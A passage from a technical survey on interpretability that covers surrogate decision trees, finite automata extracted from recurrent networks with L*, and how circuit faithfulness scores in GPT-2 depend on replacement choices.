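A surrogate can also replace the model. Zhou and colleagues extracted a tree from a forest that diagnosed severe depression from an 88-question survey. The tree asks at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. If clinicians use the tree itself, its path is how they reached the result, even if chance helped determine the tree's structure. Before treating the path as the forest's reasoning, we would at least need to get the same tree from repeated extractions.

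### Trees that match exactly

For some models an exact surrogate exists. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, converted random forests into single trees that give the same answer on every possible input. The cut-offs in a forest divide the inputs into a finite number of boxes, and the forest's answer is constant inside each one. Their algorithm searches for the smallest tree that matches the forest in every box. Even checking whether a tree matches a forest exactly is NP-hard in general, but the algorithm found the smallest tree for forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each.

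| Data | Whole forest | Smallest exact tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pulsar detection | 43 | 12 |
| Reoffending | 47 | 37 |
| Credit | 47 | 39 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 |

These trees are a counterexample to the claim that every surrogate must be wrong somewhere, though they fit Rudin's remark that a perfect explanation makes the original unnecessary. A perfect match can still be unreadable, since few people could follow a tree with 890 leaves. The tree also doesn't reproduce the forest's steps, which include a vote.

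Much of the exact tree's size comes from handling inputs that may never occur. For breast cancer, the exact tree with the fewest levels had 2,279 leaves on average. Removing splits with no training examples on one side left 36 leaves and lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 94.6%. The smaller tree is no longer guaranteed to match the original model on every input. Vidal and Ferry describe later methods that shrink a forest while guaranteeing identical answers only within a region of plausible inputs. Vidal and colleagues note that an exact match is typically not achievable for neural networks.

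### Gender bias in BERT-based models

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) extracted decision trees with a statistical guarantee from four language models, two sizes each of BERT and the related RoBERTa. They gave each model sentences with the first word missing, such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and recorded whether it preferred "she" or "he". Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations give 360 possible sentences.

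The usual realizable bound requires a tree that makes no mistakes on the sample. Ozaki and colleagues extended it to trees that make up to k mistakes. The idea is to choose a sample size m for which

|G| · P[at most k mistakes in m inputs, if the true rate is ε] ≤ δ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tree with at most k sample mistakes disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of D. They used ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. For trees with three tests, they counted 3²² (about 31 billion) candidates and required 124 inputs when k = 0, which makes the left side 3²² × 0.8¹²⁴, or about 0.03. Allowing ten mistakes raised the requirement to 277 inputs. Across all their settings, the requirement ranged from 124 to 546.

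They kept the assumption that some tree in the class matches the model, but the inequality doesn't depend on it. The assumption only ensures that some tree makes few enough mistakes to pass. Without it, the search may find no such tree, and the user will see this. Small trees did fail in the experiments. Trees needed at least 10 tests to get down to five mistakes, and 18 to get down to zero.

Occupation mattered most in the extracted trees. "Nurse → female" accounted for half of the most frequent rules, followed by rules linking industrialists, footballers and boxers to "he". An earlier study had found similar biases in the same models using a different extraction method. The design also avoids correlated features. If all combinations are equally likely, occupation is independent of location and birth period, so neither can stand in for it.

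The guarantee is too weak to support claims about particular occupations. Each occupation appears in 45 of the 360 sentences, or 12.5%, so a tree could be wrong in every sentence about nurses and still satisfy a limit of 20%. Because only 360 sentences are possible, running them all would give the exact fidelity for each occupation and make a bound unnecessary.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

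Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested an auditor on models with known flaws. Using data from a large stroke trial, they trained four kinds of model, including neural networks and boosted trees, to predict each of two outcomes, which gave eight models. They then made three flawed copies of each. One underestimated risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one predicted an implausible jump in risk at some cut-off.

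The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which were flawed, and could only run them on inputs it chose. Each reply had to include a surrogate formula and a separate list of problems.

The surrogates matched the models closely, with an average R squared of 0.976 on the log-odds (the scale on which the models add up risk), but they were long, with a median of 128 terms. The problem lists included the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this amounts to success on 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%.

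The study's evidence that the flaws were detected comes from the problem lists, so it doesn't show that the close surrogates revealed them. Two of its results suggest that fidelity is a poor guide to whether a surrogate contains a flaw. First, an analyst fitted a 42-term formula to each model for comparison. The formula had no terms for the feature combinations that defined the eight planted subgroups, but its R squared was at least 0.90 for every model. Second, the one flaw that the auditor missed was a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder in a logistic regression. The auditor's surrogates were most faithful for logistic regressions, with an average R squared of 0.995. The missed flaw was also the smallest of the planted reversals.

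A rough calculation shows why a high R squared can hide such flaws. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 1.5, and the model wrongly lowers them by 1 for 6% of patients. A surrogate that reproduces everything except this shift misses a variance of 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056, so its R squared is still about 0.96. Yet for a patient in that subgroup whose true risk is 50%, the model predicts 27%.

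The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test of the model's average behaviour. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that further checks did not find in the model. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the unflawed models. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs in which it found one.

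A script written to query the models for the three kinds of flaw, using a list of established risk factors, found all 24. The language model had no such list, but its instructions described the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment does not show how well it would detect a kind that nobody had described to it.

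## Finite automata fitted to sequence networks

A decision tree tests a fixed list of features, but a network that reads text or event logs has to handle strings of any length. Researchers often explain such networks with finite automata, which can read a string of any length using a fixed number of states. Finite automata can't perform some simple tasks, though, because those tasks need memory that grows with the input.

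### Regular languages and balanced parentheses

A deterministic finite automaton consists of an alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. In this field, a language is any set of strings, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. The strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s form a regular language, since the earlier automaton with two states accepts exactly those strings.

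The language of a network that classifies strings as positive or negative is the set of strings it classifies as positive. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* and remark that the language may rarely be regular in practice. If it isn't regular, no finite automaton matches the network on every string, and the case is misspecified.

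Balanced parentheses are the standard example of a language that isn't regular, because no finite automaton accepts exactly the balanced strings. A string can begin with any number of opening parentheses, but an automaton has only finitely many states, so two beginnings of different lengths, i and j, must lead to the same state. From there, the automaton accepts or rejects any continuation regardless of which beginning it read. But i closing parentheses balance only the first beginning, so the automaton gets one of the two strings wrong.

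The same reasoning gives the number of states a language needs. Two beginnings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always produces two strings that are both in the language or both outside it. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) sets out the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which a language is regular if and only if it has finitely many classes of equivalent beginnings, and its smallest automaton has one state per class. Parentheses nested at most d deep have one class for each current depth from 0 to d, and one for beginnings that no continuation can make valid. An automaton for depth 8 therefore needs 10 states.

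### How L* learns an automaton

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, finds the smallest automaton for a regular language with two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the strings in the language. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

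L* records the answers in a table with beginnings of strings as rows and endings as columns. Each cell shows whether the beginning followed by the ending is in the language, and beginnings with identical rows count as one state. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) works through an example with the language of strings that repeat "ab" zero or more times.

1. At first the only ending is the empty one. The empty string is in the language, while "a" and "b" are not, so L* proposes an automaton with two states.
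2. This automaton treats "a" and "b" alike. Because it accepts "ab", it also accepts "bb", which is a counterexample.
3. L* adds the ending "b" as a second column, which separates "a" from "b".
4. The table now has three different rows. The automaton with three states is correct, and L* stops.

If the language is regular and all the answers are correct, L* finishes with the smallest automaton for that language. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the automaton's size and the length of the longest counterexample.

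A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state. When the language belongs to a network, running the network answers any membership query. Equivalence queries are much harder. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether they give the same output on all strings. But an algorithm can decide this for two deterministic automata that assign a number to each string, in time that grows with the cube of the number of states.

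No algorithm can determine, for every recurrent network and automaton, whether the two assign the same probabilities to all strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove this with a single-state automaton that assigns a probability to each string. They construct a network that simulates a computer program as it reads a string of a's. The network assigns the same probabilities as the automaton while the program runs, and different ones if it halts. An algorithm that could compare the two could therefore determine whether any given program halts, and no such algorithm exists.

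Limiting the strings' length makes the comparison possible in principle, but it is still EXP-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time). Even for networks that store their numbers in a few bits, it is NP-hard to decide whether some string up to a given length has a probability gap above a given size.

These are worst-case results about specially constructed networks, so a particular trained network may be easier to compare with an automaton. They also concern agreement on every string. A random sample of strings from D is enough to estimate how often the two disagree on D, as with any other surrogate.

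### Random and guided searches for counterexamples

Answering an equivalence query approximately requires a way to search for counterexamples. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) compared random testing with a search guided by the network's hidden states.

The guided search divides the possible hidden states into regions and treats each region as a state of a second automaton. It starts with one region and explores the second automaton alongside the one L* proposed. When the two conflict, it runs the network on the strings involved. If L*'s automaton is wrong about one of them, that string is the counterexample. Otherwise, one region contains hidden states that behave differently, and the search splits that region. The search checks every counterexample against the network, so none is false. But the two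 automata could agree and still both differ from the network.

Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM (two standard designs), to recognise balanced strings made of parentheses and the letters a to z. The training strings were nested up to 11 levels deep, and both networks classified all of the roughly 44,600 correctly. Each extraction could take up to 400 seconds. The random tester drew up to 1,000 strings of each length, starting with the shortest.

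Each automaton that L* proposed recognised balanced parentheses up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The table shows the depth each search reached.

| Network | Search | Depth reached | Fidelity on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Random | 2 | 87.12% |
| GRU | Guided | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random | 3 | 94.19% |
| LSTM | Guided | 8 | 99.98% |

An automaton that accepted every string would have scored about 60%, because 36% of the strings in one training set and 43% in the other were unbalanced.

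With the GRU, the random tester found its second counterexample after 33 seconds and found no more after that. The guided search took at most 11 seconds to find each counterexample. Its second-to-last was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though the network had classified every training string correctly.

Testing on random strings is unlikely to reveal that an automaton handles nesting only to depth 2, because few random strings are both balanced and nested more deeply. If each symbol is equally likely, about 1 in 34,000 strings of length 20 is both. On random strings of that length, the depth-2 automaton would therefore match a correct network more than 99.99% of the time, although it scored only 87% on the training strings.

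Weiss and colleagues also tested an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the guided search found within seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L* then produced an automaton with 134 states, whose fidelity on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. They conclude that evidence from test sets should be treated with "extreme caution".

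### Errors confined to deep strings

Suppose a network recognises balanced parentheses perfectly, and a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the strings in D are nested more than d levels deep. An automaton that is correct up to depth d can disagree with the network only on those strings.

| Correct up to depth | States | Largest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 10 | 0.4% |
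| 12 | 14 | 0.02% |

Each extra state halves the largest possible disagreement, so adding states can make the class error as small as we like, but never zero. The errors all occur on deeply nested strings. The automaton with 10 states has at least 99.6% fidelity, yet it rejects every balanced string nested more than 8 levels deep. With 14 states, about 48% of random test sets of 3,000 strings would contain no string deep enough to reveal an error.

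Someone who sees each counterexample add one more level to the automaton may guess that the network counts open parentheses, which no single automaton in the series would suggest. That guess predicts the right answer at any depth, but it goes beyond the evidence, because the GRU was trained on nothing deeper than 11 levels and had already accepted one unbalanced string.

### Networks with finite precision

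Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a recurrent network of fixed size has finitely many hidden states. One could therefore object that the network is itself a finite automaton, so some automaton always matches it exactly. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof that GRUs and simple recurrent networks with finite precision are equivalent in power to finite automata. The proof about parentheses then applies to the network too, so the network must fail at some depth.

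The objection is correct, but the exact automaton may be far too large to explain anything. The GRU in the parentheses experiment had two layers with 50 numbers each. If each number takes 32 bits, there are 2³²⁰⁰ possible hidden states, or about 10⁹⁶³. Many may be equivalent or impossible to reach, so the smallest exact automaton could have far fewer states, but it might still be too large for a person to read. Whether a case is misspecified then depends on the state budget, the number of states the explanation class allows.

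Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on languages defined by small random automata. In 36 cases, extraction with a small budget recovered exactly the training language.

The argument is slightly different for transformers, which attend to the whole input instead of compressing it into a hidden state of fixed size. If the input has a maximum length, there are finitely many possible inputs, and an automaton could match the transformer by storing each one. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that for some idealised transformers, even the smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially larger. Growth of the form 2^(2ⁿ) gives about 4 billion states for n = 5 and about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

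### Automata with a statistical guarantee

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted automata that are probably approximately correct. They built on a variant of L* that Angluin had proposed for cases where nobody can answer equivalence queries exactly. The i-th equivalence query becomes a test on

m = [i·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / ε

random strings, and the automaton passes if it agrees with the network on all of them. The tests grow because L* may run many of them, and each one is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck. The formula limits this chance to δ/2ⁱ for test i, so the total stays below δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, the first test uses 74 strings and the tenth uses 199. An automaton that passes disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of D, with confidence 1 − δ. This holds whether or not the network's language is regular.

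If the language isn't regular, every automaton may fail its test, and L* may never stop. Mayr and Yovine's version, Bounded L*, therefore stops when the automaton has too many states or the queries become too long. The last automaton has then failed its test, but the result of the test is still informative. If it disagreed with the network on k of m strings, Mayr's analysis limits its disagreement rate to

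[ln C(m, k) + ln(1/δ)] / (m − k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of m. With 5 disagreements in the tenth test, the observed rate is 2.5% and the limit is 12.7%. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, later derived a limit that covers any outcome of the algorithm instead of one particular run. In this example it is 29%. Testing the final automaton on a few thousand fresh strings would usually give a tighter limit than either formula.

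Mayr points out that a larger state limit may not help, because there may be no automaton that passes. Mayr ran the algorithm 20 times, with a limit of 10 states, on an LSTM that had learned its task badly. Every run reached the limit. The runs produced six different automata, with 11 to 13 states, because each run tested different random strings. Each automaton disagreed with the network on less than 5% of test strings. As with extracted trees, several surrogates with different structures were about equally faithful.

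The guarantee also depends on how the test strings are generated. At each step, Khmelnitsky and colleagues either stop, with a fixed probability p, or add a random symbol, which gives an average length of 1/p − 1. With p = 0.1, the average is 9 symbols, and only about 0.5% of strings have 50 or more. An automaton could be wrong about all of those long strings and still pass the test.

### Checking a property of the network

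People often extract an automaton to check whether the network obeys a rule, such as "the network never accepts a sequence in which a customer pays for an empty cart". If the automaton breaks the rule, the error may be in the automaton and not in the network.

Mayr and colleagues found such false alarms in a network trained on sequences of actions in a car's cruise control. The rule was that braking may occur only after acceleration, with no other braking in between. They extracted seven automata within the time limit, and five of them accepted sequences that broke the rule. But the network rejected all the violating sequences that the check produced. They then generated 2 million random sequences for each of these five automata and found no rule-breaking sequence that both the automaton and the network accepted.

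Their alternative is to learn an automaton for the violations themselves. A membership query now asks whether the network accepts a string and the string breaks the rule. The two possible results have different strengths:

- If the learned automaton accepts nothing and passes its test, violations make up at most a share ε of D, with confidence 1 − δ.
- If it accepts anything, the network certainly breaks the rule, because L* builds an accepting state only after a membership query has found an actual violation.

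This method found no violations in any run on the cruise-control network. On a network that modelled an online shop, it found violations that Mayr and colleagues had deliberately included in the training data, and the automaton showed the click sequences that led to them.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues still learn an automaton for the network, but they check each proposed automaton against the rule. If the automaton accepts a string that breaks the rule, they run the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real; otherwise, they use the string as a counterexample to improve the automaton. Loops in the automaton can also suggest families of violations. The rule can be regular even if the network's language isn't. For example, the set of valid XML documents is not regular, but for a fixed list of tags, an automaton can check that a closing tag appears somewhere after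 every opening tag.

With both methods, errors in the automaton can't produce a false alarm, but they can hide a violation. A finding of no violations therefore applies only to strings that are reasonably likely in D.

### Shortcuts that skip the states

An automaton processes a string of 100 symbols in 100 steps. A transformer with a few layers has too few layers to work this way, but Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that shallow transformers can still reproduce any finite automaton exactly.

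One construction combines transitions instead of following states. For the automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s is even, each 1 means "swap the state" and each 0 means "keep it". In 1101, the first pair combines to "keep" and the second to "swap", so the whole string amounts to "swap". Each round of pairing halves the number of pieces, so 100 symbols take seven rounds. For a large class of automata, which Liu and colleagues call solvable, a fixed number of layers is enough for strings of any length. One layer can handle the even-or-odd task by using attention to count all the 1s at once and checking whether the count is even.

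They also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs had over 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On the even-or-odd task, accuracy fell on longer strings and on strings where 1s were more or less common than in training. Accuracy was also lower for counts of 1s that had been rare in training, which suggests that the networks were counting. LSTMs, which update a state after each symbol, had perfect accuracy in these tests.

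In a random string of 100 bits, the number of 1s is between 30 and 70 more than 99.99% of the time. A network that had learned only which counts in that range are even would match the two-state automaton on almost every test string, but it might misclassify a string containing three 1s.

The automaton poorly describes the steps of such a network, because the network's intermediate value is a count rather than one of the two states. This would be true even if the network handled every count up to 100 correctly and matched the automaton on every string of that length. Liu and colleagues don't say that their trained networks follow the constructions in their proofs. They interpreted only a few simple networks, and in one trained on movements along a line, some attention patterns matched the construction. They also trained transformers to write out intermediate states, and these transformers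 kept perfect accuracy on the changed and longer strings.

### Weighted automata for transformers

A language model outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so a matching surrogate must output numbers too. In a weighted automaton, each transition has a weight, and each state has a start weight and an end weight. The value of a path is the product of its weights, and the value of a string is the sum of the values of all paths that spell it.

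*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to convert a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton. The method first rewrites the transformer's attention as a recurrent network that keeps running totals. These totals depend on a query, a list of numbers computed from the last token, so the recurrent network needs the query before it has read that token. To read a text from left to right, it would therefore have to keep separate totals for every possible last token.

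The second step uses a table called a Hankel matrix, which is much like the one in L*. Its rows are beginnings of strings, its columns are endings, and each cell holds the recurrent network's output for the combined string. The number of states is the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others, rather than the number of different rows as in L*. If the rank is small, a small weighted automaton matches the network exactly up to the chosen length. Otherwise, the method keeps only the most important part of the table, and the error on any string up to that length is at most the size of the discarded part times a factor that depends on the length limit, the alphabet and the number of states.

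The table is the main obstacle, because its size grows exponentially with the length limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion strings of up to two tokens. The table would have that many rows and that many columns, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on real transformers, and they regard the table's size as the main reason automata have not yet helped verify practical language models.

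A much smaller alphabet makes automata practical again. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) fits them to records of the steps that language-model agents take, instead of the tokens they produce. Construction takes milliseconds, and the automata help predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop failing runs early. The method uses only recorded runs and makes no membership queries, so it cannot test what an agent would have done after a sequence of steps that never occurred.

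## Circuits and the scores used to judge them

A circuit cannot run alone, so researchers have to substitute something for the rest of the model before they can score the circuit. The choice of substitute can greatly change a circuit's score, and can even change which of two circuits scores higher.

### A faithfulness test step by step

Researchers describe the network as a graph. In GPT-2 small, the language model that most of this work studies, the nodes are usually 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers (blocks that process each position in the text separately), plus the input and the output. Each edge carries one node's output to a later node. Khadka reports roughly 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subgraph, a subset of these edges that connects the input to the output.

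Indirect object identification (IOI) is a much-studied task. For example, given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the correct continuation is "Mary". A faithfulness test has four steps.

1. Run the intact model on the prompt and record its output.
2. Choose a replacement value for every edge outside the circuit.
3. Run the model on the prompt again. Edges in the circuit carry whatever their source node now computes, and all other edges carry their replacement values.
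4. Compare the two outputs, and average the result over many prompts.

The replacement values are usually those from a run on another prompt (resampling), averages over a set of prompts (mean replacement) or zeros (zero replacement).

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that resampling and averaging delete only information that varies between prompts. If the next word is a name in every prompt, the edges outside the circuit can still carry that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name is right. Setting those edges to zero removes that information too, so the circuit also has to determine that the next word is a name.

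Zero replacement can also stop the circuit's own components from working normally. Suppose a component in the circuit outputs max(0, x + b − 5), where x comes through the circuit and b, which comes from outside it, is always 5. In the intact model, the component outputs x whenever x is positive. Mean replacement leaves b at 5, so it changes nothing. Zero replacement sets b to 0, so the component outputs 0 unless x is above 5.

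### The size limit and the replacement rule

The whole model is also a circuit, and a perfectly faithful one, because it leaves nothing to replace. Without a size limit, every case would be realizable, but the explanation would be as complicated as the model. The explanation class is therefore the set of circuits with up to a certain number of edges, run with a particular kind of replacement.

Class error here comes from the size limit, which can exclude edges that the model uses, and from the replacement rule, which overwrites outside signals that the circuit may depend on. These two sources interact. In the example above, the edge that supplies b counts toward the size limit under zero replacement but can be left out under mean replacement. The same set of edges also computes a different function under each kind of replacement, so it is a different surrogate in each case.

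Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a program called Tracr compiled it from written code. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information that one edge carries to an attention head is each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information, and the circuit needs the edge only under zero replacement. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used resampling, but it compared their results with the circuit needed under zero replacement, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit needed under resampling, each recovered it perfectly.

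### Scores above 100% and below zero

In the original test, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one. Miller and colleagues changed details of the test, such as whether to replace whole nodes or single edges, whether to replace them with averages or resampled values, and whether to distinguish between positions in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. A score above 100% means the circuit separates the names more strongly than the model does, which can happen if it omits components that favour the wrong name.

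The score also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.05, or about 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 1,000%)/2, or about 538%. The first score is close to 100% only because the circuit's shortfall on one prompt nearly cancels its excess on the other. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of variation in the IOI circuit, which scored tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

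*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that the extreme values are largely harmless. They mostly occur on prompts where the model barely favours either answer, so the score divides by a number close to zero. Before the division, the gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those prompts. This explains the outliers well, but on ordinary prompts, errors in opposite directions can still cancel in an average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids that cancellation because it is never negative.

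### The two MIB scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, separate two goals that people often combine under the word "faithfulness". One is to find components that help the model perform a task, and the other is to find everything that affects its behaviour on the task, including components that make it worse. Both scores start from

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

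where m is a logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. The empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. To avoid choosing one size limit, the benchmark asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k from 0 to 1.

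The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures performance, so higher is better. Of the two scores, only the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures fidelity, meaning closeness to the model, and its best value is 0. If a method's circuits all had f = 1.3, its CMD would be 0.3 and its CPR would be 1.3, which is better than a perfect copy of the model would get.

Random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on the language models. The best methods reached 0.01 to 0.03 on IOI, but no lower than 0.18 on a set of difficult science questions for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores depend little on circuits small enough to read, because sizes below 1% of the edges make up only 1% of the integral's range. A method whose circuits were useless up to that size and perfect above it would still get a CMD of about 0.01.

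The benchmark also includes a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a random edge in that circuit above a random edge outside it 81% of the time. Ranking edges at random would give about 50%.

### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

If researchers use a faithfulness score to choose between circuits, it should at least put them in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit in two ways:

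- F, the faithfulness score, is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between model and circuit on 100 prompts, under whichever replacement is being studied.
- Q, the behavioural criterion, is usually the share of answers on which circuit and model coincide on 100 other prompts, always under resampling.

A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F.

Geng and colleagues first made circuits by random editing, so that the quality of search methods would not affect the results. They started from published circuits for four tasks and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit. Besides IOI, the tasks were Greater-Than (continuing "from 1732 to 17" with a later year), Docstring (predicting the next argument name in Python documentation) and Acronym (predicting an acronym's letters). The table shows how often F misranked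 a pair of edited circuits.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than with zeros, following the score was slightly worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better F had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

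Misranking was more common among circuits found by automated methods. Geng and colleagues ran four such methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits from the same method. Under resampling, F misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. The losses were small, though, averaging 0.9 to 2.0 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to context distortion, in which replacing outside signals changes the inputs that the circuit's components receive, as happened to the component that needed b = 5. A circuit may therefore score better because it tolerates the replacement values rather than because it reproduces the model better. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error also appeared on fresh prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the outside connections, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 of the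 100 pairs, at least one selection put the circuits in the right order on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

### How strong the evidence for misranking is

Geng and colleagues also measured the criterion Q under resampling, so the problem affects Q too. When F uses resampling as well, both measures place the circuit in the same kind of altered context. Context distortion alone can't explain why they disagree in that case, so there must be another difference between them.

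One such difference is that answer agreement compares only the top answers, while divergence compares the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit A gives 0.95 and 0.05, and circuit B gives 0.48 and 0.52. Only A has the same top answer as the model, but B's probabilities are closer to the model's, with a divergence of 0.01 compared with 0.69 for A. A reader who wants to know how confident the model is should prefer B, so calling B the worse circuit depends on accepting answer agreement as the standard. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can rank circuits differently. They found similar misranking rates with two other scores, but those scores measure how strongly a circuit favours the correct answer, which is also different from agreement with the model.

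Many of the pairs misranked under resampling also have no reliable order, because the differences between them could be due to chance. The median loss among misranked pairs of edited circuits was 1 point, which on most of these tasks means 3 answers out of 300 (100 prompts with three replacements each). The standard error of the difference in Q is about 2 points if only one of the two circuits matches the model on 4% of prompts. Among the 50,535 pairs of edited circuits on the four tasks, F misranked only 0.7% with a loss of at least 5 points under resampling, compared with 5.9% with averages and 21% with zeros.

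Serious misranking thus occurs mainly when the score and the criterion use different replacements. This is good evidence that the choice of replacement matters, but it doesn't show that zeros are wrong and resampling is right. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q with zeros, the scores under resampling might have looked unreliable. The large rise on Greater-Than is also harder to interpret because Q on that task measures accuracy instead of fidelity. It is the share of answers that give a later year, whether or not the model gives the same year.

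The 96 corrected pairs also need a comparison, because with 50 independent attempts, a 6% chance of success per attempt would be enough to correct about 95% of pairs. The check on fresh prompts shows that the corrections are reproducible, but the same search might also reverse many rankings that were right to begin with. If it did, the experiment would show that the order of similar circuits depends on context, but not which order is correct. That would still be a reason not to choose between similar circuits based on one score.

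### Seven analytic choices

Geng and colleagues studied how to choose between given circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much the reported explanation depends on the analyst. The motive was legal, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's general logic, and that document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write an incompatible one.

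Mahale studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the objective for finding edges, the kind of replacement, the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 52.3% produced no circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a statement about which layers perform the task and how widely the circuit is spread.

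Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that a widely distributed circuit in the early layers performs the task. The next most common (28.5%) was that a sparse circuit in the late layers does. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

Size accounts for much of this disagreement. All circuits with 5,000 edges or more, over a third of the total, led to the same statement because they include nearly every component. Among circuits of equal size, the overall disagreement rate was 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the methods find something about the model. The 27% is an average across sizes. The rate was zero for the largest circuits and 34% to 58% for sizes up to 2,000 edges.

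Many of the circuits were also poor explanations. A third had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Disagreement between such circuits is weak evidence about disagreement between faithful ones.

Miller and colleagues argue that analysts who use different replacements are studying different tasks. This is another possible defence, but it explains little of the disagreement here, since standardising the kind of replacement only reduced it from 73.2% to 70.1%. Standardising the evaluation metric had the largest effect of the seven, and still left 59.4%.

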